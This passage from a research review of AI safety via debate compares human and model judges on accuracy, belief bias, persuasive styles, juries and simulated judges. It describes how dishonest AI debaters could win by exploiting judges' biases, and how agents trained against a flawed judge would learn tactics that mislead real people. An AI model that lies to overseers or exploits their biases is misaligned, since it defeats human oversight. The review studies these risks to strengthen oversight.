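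Geirhos and colleagues used this measure to compare people with convolutional networks, the type of classifier that judged the digit debates, on altered photographs of everyday objects. For line drawings, and for pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, kappa between networks and people was close to zero. People agreed with one another well beyond chance, and the networks agreed with one another even more. These networks saw whole pictures, so the study doesn't directly test a judge that sees six pixels, but it is a good reason not to assume that a classifier's mistakes resemble people's.

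### The same debates, judged by people and by models

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. They checked the statements against published sources but did not have experts verify them. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn and no hidden text to quote from.

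Each judge picked a statement before the debate and again after it. The five experiments involved 507 people, and the main comparison was between 92 who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant. Nobody took part in more than one session.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. With a consultant, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

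The human evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the two groups were already ten points apart before anyone had read an argument. Chance could explain the difference between their final scores, 53 right out of 92 and 39 out of 80. The case for debate therefore depends on how people changed their minds. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing, so it isn't clear that what they learned from the debate helped them answer the new question.

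Carro and colleagues then gave the debates to eight models. The table shows results for people and six of the models, and separates the wrong answers that judges corrected from the right answers they abandoned.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
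| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | – | – |

The rise for people is statistically significant, but among the models only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell with a consultant, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and its final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

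### Unequal room for improvement

People started below 50% accuracy, while the larger models already knew most of the answers, probably from their training data. A judge that starts at 92.9% can't gain 16 points. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks.

A judge's starting accuracy affects whether debate appears to help or harm, as well as how much the judge can gain. People and Claude Sonnet 4 both abandoned about one in ten of their right answers. This lowered people's accuracy only a little, because few of them had the right answer to begin with, but it lowered Claude's a lot. If people had started with 85.3% right and had corrected and abandoned answers at the same rates, they would have finished at about 81.5%, and debate would have appeared to harm their accuracy.

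This calculation is rough because only four people abandoned a right answer, and the questions that a well-informed model gets wrong may be unusually hard. Still, it shows that people can gain and a model can lose even if both respond to arguments in the same way. GPT-5.2 did better than people on both measures in the table, although its total gain was a third as large as theirs.

Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the defender of the true statement went first and 27.3% when that defender went second, so it sided with the first debater in about 70% of cases. Unequal room doesn't explain this drop. Llama-3.1-8B also favored the first debater, and its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 62.8% when the true side went second, though that difference could be due to chance. An experimenter who always put the true side first would have overestimated these judges' accuracy.

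### Giving a model a false belief

To make the model judges' starting points more like those of the human judges, Carro and colleagues tried to give half of the models a false general belief, for instance that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They gave the other half the true belief. For the human judges, they had recruited roughly equal numbers of people who already held each view.

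The simplest method was to state the belief in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A second method added a persona to the prompt, with attributes such as religion, gender and political affiliation. The third method, persona capping, alters a model's internal activity while it runs. The researchers had the model answer science questions as characters who would plausibly hold the true belief (an astronomer, say) or the false one (someone afraid of flying). They subtracted the model's average activity when it answered as an ordinary assistant, which left a direction, v, associated with the character. At eight layers of the network, a program then adjusted the activity h by the rule

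h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activity already points in that direction and τ is a minimum. If the minimum is 2 and the measurement is 1.5, the program adds half a unit of v. If the measurement is 3, it changes nothing.

Carro and colleagues tested the steering on three small open models, whose internals they could edit. With steering alone, 58.0% of answers before the debate matched the intended belief, only slightly above the 50% expected if steering had no effect. Stating the belief in the prompt instead raised this to 76.3%, and combining all three methods raised it to 79.0%, not significantly better than the prompt alone. Steering also damaged some of Gemma's correct knowledge. Debate didn't significantly improve any of the models under any method, and it made Qwen2.5-7B much worse. With all three methods combined, the accuracy of Qwen judges with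 a false belief fell from 30.7% to 4.1% after debate.

The larger models received their beliefs through the prompt alone. The table gives their accuracy before and after debate, with people for comparison.

| Judge | Judges with the false belief | Judges with the true belief | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% → 44.4% | 61.7% → 70.2% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% → 20.2% | 97.0% → 100% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
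| GPT-4o | 17.7% → 26.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% → 7.6% | 99.0% → 100% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% → 5.6% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% → 8.1% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

All five models now started near 50%, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly overall. GPT-5.2, which had gained from debate when it had no assigned belief, now moved further towards whatever it had been told to believe. Claude Sonnet 4 did the same to a lesser extent. This may be partly because a debate always includes an advocate for the judge's existing view. With a consultant, who might argue for either side, the Claude judges with a false belief improved from 11% to 21%, but those with the true belief fell from 92% to 75%.

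These results seem to be better evidence that models respond to debate differently from people, but assigned beliefs do not closely resemble real ones. The models' answers to specific questions matched their assigned general belief 87% of the time, whereas people's answers matched their own general belief only 67% of the time. For example, a person who doubts that supersonic airliners ever flew may still have heard of the American ban. The prompt also told the model both to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that never changed its position may have been following the first instruction, and Carro and colleagues accept that this could account for some of the mixed results. A better test would use questions that the models get wrong without being prompted to.

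### Personas that made models less like people

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested a subject on which people have strong opinions, using 121 claims about COVID-19, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. Half of the 68 human judges held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. GPT-4o made the arguments and could cite sources that the judges couldn't open.

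People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Most of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream views, who scored 71.1% after debates and 55.9% after consultancies. Sceptics scored 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the consultancies came first and Rahman and colleagues then invited back only 51 of the 68 people. They favoured those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, and this group may have learned more from debates than all 68 would have.

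Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with three kinds of model judge. The first was GPT-4o without information about any person. The second was GPT-4o given a real participant's age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs, which the debaters also knew in one version. The third was the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, also without personal information.

Debate beat consultancy for every judge, so a researcher using any of these models would have chosen the same protocol as one using the human data. Khan and colleagues found the same agreement on protocols in their hidden-text experiments, although people were more accurate than model judges throughout. On COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o without a persona almost exactly matched people's accuracy after debate, at 69.8%. Adding personas meant to make the model more human raised its accuracy to 77.3%, or 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona. Rahman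 and colleagues see this as promising for automated oversight, but it makes the model a worse stand-in for people because its accuracy is further from theirs.

In a claim-by-claim comparison after debates, plain GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human judge 67.9% of the time, and GPT-4o with a persona did so 66.1% of the time. Rahman and colleagues tested these figures against 50%, but two judges who are each about 70% accurate would agree on roughly 58% of claims if their mistakes were unrelated. With 58% as the chance level, kappa is about 0.24 for the plain model. The model with a persona was more accurate, which raises its chance level to about 61%, and its kappa is only 0.12 or 0.13. The plain model had almost the same accuracy as people but shared only a modest part of their pattern of mistakes.

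Personas did raise agreement in consultancies, from 52.2% to 64.7%. A person's prior views may matter more when there is only one advocate. But none of these figures measures how a model and a person respond to identical arguments, because the model judges asked their own questions and the advocates could give them different answers. We also don't know how often two people with similar views would have agreed, which is the natural standard for judging a simulated person.

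### Agreement on individual cases

Few studies of AI debate compare people and models case by case. Carro and colleagues report each group's accuracy but not how often a person and a model agreed, though they have released their data. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) describes a small check in which three students each judged 50 debates between a smaller and a larger version of Llama 2. They agreed with the model judge 43, 41 and 38 times, or 81.3% overall. This agreement is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the larger model may simply have been the better debater. If the students and the model judge had each favoured it 80% of the time, they would have agreed on 68% of debates by chance.

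Research on persuasion offers more data, although it measures whether an argument changes someone's mind, not whether it leads them to the truth. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, and had eight models play the original poster. The models' agreement with the real posters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about only 59% of the replies, when guessing would give 50%. Some models were too easy to persuade and others too hard, but they agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

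It's hard to say how bad this is, because a stranger's change of mind depends on much that a forum post doesn't reveal, and another person might not have predicted it any better. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, reduced this problem by collecting more information about each person. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on three topics before and after reading comments, then had six models simulate each participant individually. When a model was given a person's actual starting opinion, its average prediction was usually close to the human average, but its individual predictions were much less reliable. GPT-5 Mini typically missed a person's final answer by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, leaving an average bias of about a hundredth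 of a point, the smallest of the six.

Every model failed without the starting opinions, and details about demographics and personality made no consistent difference. This suggests that experimenters who want to simulate a particular judge should measure what that judge believes about the question, rather than rely on a model to infer it from age and politics.

Agreement between model judges and people also depends on whether they are ranking speeches or scoring them. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with people on 631 debate speeches, each of which 15 people had rated from 1 to 5. The stronger models tended to rank the speeches much as people did but gave them lower scores. One of them, Qwen-72B, gave human-written speeches about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by the old model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings.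 A judge like this could be a good stand-in for picking the better of two speeches, but a bad one when a speech has to reach a fixed score to earn a reward.

Experimenters who compare agents also need the stand-in to rank them correctly. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) finds that the ranking of AI persuaders depends partly on which simulated listener they face. An ordinary language model playing the listener responded too readily to a naive persuader, while a listener built around an explicit network of beliefs changed its beliefs less. A debater could therefore seem to improve only because it suits one kind of simulated listener.

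Agreement can also depend on which people the model is compared with. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. A sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced the judges but not the model. Law students in the original experiment had also disregarded the portrayal, so the model matched the students reasonably well and the judges poorly.

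It seems wise to keep collecting some human ratings even after checking a model judge against people. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having the model rate every item and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of item on which the model predicts human ratings poorly. The human sample corrects the overall estimate, so the model doesn't have to be a perfect substitute. This works for measuring how a protocol performs, but it would offer less protection in training, where the agent's outputs can change until the earlier sample no longer represents them.

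### Juries

A group might do better than one unreliable judge. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but never met, and counted the majority answer as the group's verdict. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident people's answers counted for more.

These are the largest human gains in the study, but voting exaggerates the effect of the debate. A majority vote moves accuracy further from 50% in whichever direction the individuals lean. If three people are each right 45% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 42.5% of the time. If debate raises each person to 58%, the majority reaches 62%. The group therefore gains more than 19 points when each person gains 13, which is how much the individuals in these groups gained.

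Voting did little to improve the models' accuracy. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some prompted with the true belief and some with the false one, accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8%, which is not a significant change. Seven copies did no better. Weighting votes by confidence is also riskier with these models than with people, because models with a false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for people overall.

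A jury of similar models has less to gain from voting because its members make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of the error for K judges, each with error rate ε, as

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] ÷ K,

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With three judges and no correlation, voting cuts the variance to a third. With a correlation of 0.8, about 87% of it remains. In the study's own tests on whether answers were correct, the best jury of three models scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge. This may get worse as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make increasingly similar mistakes.

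Disagreement among model judges doesn't show that they make a good jury. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes a model jury that split on 37 of 60 debates and favoured the opposition in 71.7% of all 60, although the topics were meant to be balanced. The researchers dropped the jury from their main results, partly because they had no human verdicts to check it against.

Carro and colleagues also had human judges discuss a debate in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. The judges' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, though this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, their accuracy was 62.2%, but their confidence had continued to rise.

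When three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus through discussion, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a correct majority gave up the right answer or failed to agree. When the copies didn't have to agree, those in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Minority judges were at least as likely to give up a correct answer as an incorrect one.

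Mixed panels of seven, drawn from five models with varied personas, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. This fits the idea that a jury needs members with different blind spots, but the panels varied both the models and the personas, so we can't tell which helped. The study didn't test voting among mixed panels.

In a last experiment, one person discussed each debate with two models that held opposite assigned beliefs. The person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, which could be chance. The two models still disagreed after about two thirds of the discussions, so the person would usually have cast the deciding vote if the three had decided by majority.

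## Which human errors do these stand-ins miss?

The digit classifier makes most of its mistakes because it sees too little of the image. It does better with six random pixels than with four, and similar networks that see the whole image are almost always right. The classifier also misreads pixels that debaters chose in order to win, but there is less room for that error as it sees more of the image.

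A classifier that sees only some of an image's pixels makes mistakes for lack of evidence, as people do. But people also make mistakes because they already believe the wrong answer, like the way one side puts its case, or trust the machine advising them. Hiding pixels doesn't reproduce these mistakes, which more evidence may not correct.

### Beliefs that survive the evidence

Irving and colleagues list this problem first among their reasons to worry about debate. Suppose one debater, Alice, opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. A debate follows only one line of argument, and the other debater, Bob, may have to reply with a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. For example, if the judge is a traveller who is sure that expedited passports never arrive on time, Bob's best argument for a trip to Bali fails, even though that belief is false and neither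 debater holds it.

A judge can hold a strong starting belief without being biased, and enough evidence will overcome it. Suppose a judge gives the right answer a 10% chance and then hears three independent facts, each three times as likely if that answer is right. The odds go from 1:9 to 27:9, a probability of 75%. Belief bias also makes the judge give too little weight to evidence against the belief. If the judge treats each fact as only 1.5 times as likely when the answer is right, the same three facts raise the probability to 27%, and the honest debater needs six such facts to get past 50%. A classifier trained on too many 8s would start out favouring 8, but nothing in its training would teach it to discount evidence against an 8.

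Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Deans-Browne and Singmann in which prior beliefs had a larger effect than actual quality on how good everyday arguments seemed.

Irving and colleagues also worried about emotion. In their design, a debater can win by exposing a single false claim, however many other claims the opponent has made, which keeps debates short. But if a debater makes one moving argument and one dull one, the judge may go on believing the moving one even after the opponent refutes the dull one.

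They suggested several remedies, including majority votes, better instructions, training for judges, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. They also suggested giving more weight to better judges, since tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness had partly predicted belief bias. But the research they cite is hard to turn into simple advice, because studies disagreed about whether time pressure makes belief bias worse, and one found that strong negative emotions reduced it. The agents would also learn to influence the judge's bias, which helps if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurts otherwise.

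### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as amplifying whatever tendencies the judge already has. Honest debaters have a reason to point out a judge's bias if the judge is willing to adjust for it, but if the judge welcomes statements that confirm a prejudice, debaters have a reason to supply more of them.

A simplified game shows how strong this effect could be. Each agent either tells the truth or lies, and two agents of the same kind each win half of their debates. If the judge picks an honest agent over a liar 55% of the time, an agent wins more often by telling the truth, whatever its opponent does, so training pushes both agents towards always telling the truth. If the judge picks the honest agent only 45% of the time, lying wins more often either way, and training pushes both agents towards always lying.

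This is why Irving and Askell expect debate to work above some threshold of judging ability and fail below it, though they call this only an intuition. The region between failure and success could be very large, or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall short on many of them. The relevant win rate is against the best available lie, so an experiment with clumsy liars will make judges look safer than they are.

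### Keeping the judge and replacing the debaters

The digit experiment used AI agents and replaced the human judge with a classifier. Irving and Askell proposed keeping the human judge and having people play the agents. They didn't want research on people to wait until AI systems could debate in ordinary language. They also expected findings about human judges to outlast any particular training method, because the algorithms might change but humans would not.

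Choosing a task for such an experiment is difficult. The task needs a right answer that the judge doesn't know and a wrong answer that the judge could believe. The judge must be able to check some facts, but a full proof of the answer must be too long for the debate. The debaters' behavior also mustn't reveal who is lying. In the game about a hidden photograph of a cat or dog, the judge could ask each debater to name details of the picture for 15 seconds. A human liar would struggle to invent them that fast, but an AI might not, so the trick would make honesty look like a stronger strategy than it is.

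Irving and Askell report a few informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, about whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal, even the layperson who had been in the room sided with the liar. That person had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't know to correct the misunderstanding. In the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain type of problem, a judge asked questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. Two informal debates prove little, but a classifier with a fixed task can't misunderstand the question as that layperson did.

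Irving and Askell were hopeful about improving judges, using forecasting as their model. Some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals year after year, and brief training in probability still improved ordinary forecasters' results a year or two later. A developer could similarly look for or train "superjudges" instead of relying on people picked at random.

One major worry about these experiments was that their errors would mostly make debate look more reliable than it is. Domain experts may be practised only at telling the truth, so an honest debater could win because the dishonest one lied badly. Experimenters would then approve a method that fails against trained AI. Michael and colleagues reduced this problem by recruiting university debaters. Language models can now argue in these experiments, so experimenters no longer have to choose between realistic debaters and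 realistic judges.

### Persuasive style in detective debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the style of an argument can change human verdicts. The study used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. The debaters had the whole story and were told to stick to its facts, while the judges hadn't read it. Each debater gave three speeches, one to set the scene, one to make its case and one to reply to its opponent.

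Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68. In an altered debate, one side's argument and rebuttal were rewritten in a style designed to exploit one bias, while the other side's speeches stayed the same. The four styles relied on anchoring (the influence of whatever a person hears first), length, jargon, and logical fallacies such as false dilemmas. The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

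Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the style, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. This figure is half the effect of switching the style from one side to the other, which changed the vote by about 17 points. The estimates for the individual styles were all positive, but none was statistically significant.

| Style | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
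| Length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

At most 80 people judged each style, which is too few to tell an 11-point effect from a 7-point one. The figure for length is also hard to interpret because the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, so a judge who found them more convincing wasn't necessarily biased.

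The pooled figure does not describe ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues screened the altered debates with six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the style and none changed it the other way, and otherwise generated a new version. The debates they kept probably had a stronger effect than a random sample of wordy or jargon-filled ones. Because every style in the study had already changed some model's verdict, the experiment couldn't discover a style that misleads people without affecting models, which is the kind of error an experimenter with a model judge would most want to know about.

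The result also doesn't show that liars would win more debates. Honest and lying debaters can both write at length, and if both do, the effects may cancel. Liu and colleagues altered only one side at a time. Liars would gain an advantage from styles that suit a false case better than a true one, as fallacies presumably do. The models also used these styles because the experimenters told them to, so the study doesn't show how often training would produce them, although critics trained against a model judge have learned to write too much.

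Speaking order may have mattered as much as style. Judges sided with the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker accused the real culprit and 59% of the time when that speaker accused the wrong suspect. The truth seems to have made very little difference, and overall accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. But each story kept the same speaking order in all of its debates, and there were only four stories, so the first speaker's suspect may have looked guiltier regardless of who spoke first.

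Only 30% of judges correctly identified which side had used a biased style, and only 11% identified the type of bias. Those who identified the side chose it less often than everyone else did (48% of the time, compared with 63%). Noticing the bias may have protected them, but they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased.

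### Checking an answer and trusting it more

A debate judge hears two AI systems disagree, so trust in AI doesn't favour either side. But an overseer often knows which answer the system being checked has given. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied what people do in that position. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-answer questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants gave a probability, saw GPT-4's answer and argument, and gave a second probability. They gave a third after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

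The participants' final accuracy was 74% without the research questions and 73% with them. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so accepting all its answers unread would have been about as accurate as spending 16 hours checking them.

After their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, although their confidence in those rose less. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

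Finding no contradiction is strong evidence that an answer is right only if the search would probably have exposed a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. A search that finds nothing should then raise confidence only to 79%. Confidence in the wrong answers that are exposed should drop to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 63%. Recchia and colleagues found that it rose, which suggests that people overestimated how thoroughly their searches had tested the answers. Ordinary websites may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 gets wrong. GPT-4's suggested research questions didn't help much either. For the 12 questions it had answered wrongly, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

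Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an unreliable chat assistant outscored both the assistant and people working alone. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which can produce impressive scores without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55 on average, while the model gets 65% right both on the questions the person knows and on the others. Together they score 40 + 0.65 × 60 = 79. But on questions the person can't answer, which are the ones scalable oversight is about, the pair scores the same as the model alone.

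The transcripts fit this explanation. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. It was absent on the questions about long stories, where participants had five minutes and could rarely have known the answer already. The evidence is indirect, since people probably also send more messages about harder questions.

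Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with a frontier model that simply argues for its own answer. They recommend using such a model as the baseline, instead of one that argues for an answer chosen by coin toss. They also suggest showing judges the system's answer before the protocol begins, so that the experiment includes the trust real overseers would have in the system.

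Some stand-ins learn to defer, as the trained judges in the 2026 image experiments did, but those judges used correct labels to learn how far to trust the agent. A person may instead trust a model on one question because it did well on different kinds of questions. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who leans towards believing a powerful model's claim to be aligned with human goals because the model is so competent at everything else.

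### In defence of simple judges

An experimenter might still want a classifier as the judge because it isolates one cause. When human judges do badly in a detective debate, the reason could be the style, the speaking order, the story or fatigue, and Liu and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of even the four styles with several hundred people. The experimenter can find out why a judge that sees four cells of an image does badly by running it on every possible set of cells. Such a study can show whether debate works when missing information is the main obstacle, but not how much of the benefit remains when other obstacles are present.

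Irving and Askell hoped that comparisons between protocols would carry over to new settings better than absolute accuracy figures. That seems reasonable, but the effect of speaking order may not carry over. The honest player did better moving second in the digit game, while the human judges of the detective debates seemed to favour whoever spoke first. An experimenter who used the digit results to choose the order for human judges might have chosen the worse one.

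Another defence is that language models have biases too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites work in which strong model judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, but also favoured answers because of their position or length, or because the judges had written them. Recchia and colleagues cite studies that found confirmation bias in models. The detective debates also offer some support, since styles that had swayed at least one model later swayed people.

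A stand-in can share a type of bias with human judges and still make different mistakes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and agent had similar designs and training data, and that a person overseeing a superhuman system might make different kinds of mistakes.

A third option is to build human errors into the stand-in, using the detective results to estimate their size. Judges chose the side with the altered style 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% of the time when it spoke second. In log-odds, these are about 0.7 and 0, which would follow if speaking first and using the style were each worth about 0.35. An experimenter could add similar bonuses to a classifier's scores. In the invented digit game, where Bob's 5 beat Alice's 6 by 2.4 to 1.2, Alice would still have lost with a bonus of 0.7 for speaking first and using the style. In a closer game the bonus would have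 changed the result, and the experimenter could measure how many more pixels the honest player needs to overcome an opponent's bonus. A network's scores and people's votes aren't on the same scale, so 0.35 would only be a starting point.

This approach includes only the errors the experimenter already knows about. A fixed bonus also gives the agent the same advantage however long it trains, whereas an agent trained on real human verdicts would keep looking for whatever works better.

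### What a model of human judges would need

*Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a project by the team behind the detective study, aims to learn these errors from data instead of writing them in by hand. Its project page describes plans for a dataset, an analysis and a modelling framework, with a first version due by September 2026. The detective study supplies debates, verdicts and a statistical model of the average effect of style, but predicting how a particular person will judge a new debate is much harder.

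*A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, describes the data such a model would have to learn from. Each record would contain the full debate in order, the evidence each side used and its source, and the judge's verdict and reasons. Existing datasets usually have one or two of these and rarely all. With complete records, a researcher could look for anchoring by comparing verdicts with the order of speeches, or for a halo effect by checking whether judges give too much weight to well-known sources.

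These requirements are sensible, but the human studies suggest several more. For confirmation bias, the blueprint relies on features of the arguments and on the judges' stated reasons. A dataset should also record what each judge believed before the debate, because Pohl and colleagues' models needed this information to predict people's final opinions. Stated reasons are useful but can't be taken at face value, since most people in the detective study couldn't say which side had used a biased style.

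The dataset also needs questions with known answers, because otherwise a researcher can't tell bias from good judgment. One existing dataset, *This House Debates AI*, covers 100 debates between a language model and experienced human debaters. Five people judged who won each debate and rated it on 11 aspects of quality. Researchers can use these verdicts to measure how much people disagree about the same debate, but they can't tell when a judge was misled, because the verdicts are about who debated better.

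Five verdicts are also too few to learn much about any single debate. If judges split evenly, the share of five people who choose one side has a margin of error of about 44 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points takes nearly 100 verdicts per debate, or about 6,500 for a set the size of the detective study. A model that pools verdicts from similar debates can need fewer, but only if its assumptions about which debates are similar are correct.

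The data would also go out of date if agents trained against the model, so researchers would have to keep showing new debates to people and retraining the model on their verdicts.

Researchers would also need to be careful about how they use a simulated judge that makes human mistakes. It is valuable for testing a protocol because it can reveal which mistakes the protocol lets a dishonest agent exploit. But if the same judge were used to provide rewards, agents would learn to exploit those mistakes, and the more accurately the judge imitated people, the better their tactics would work on real people.
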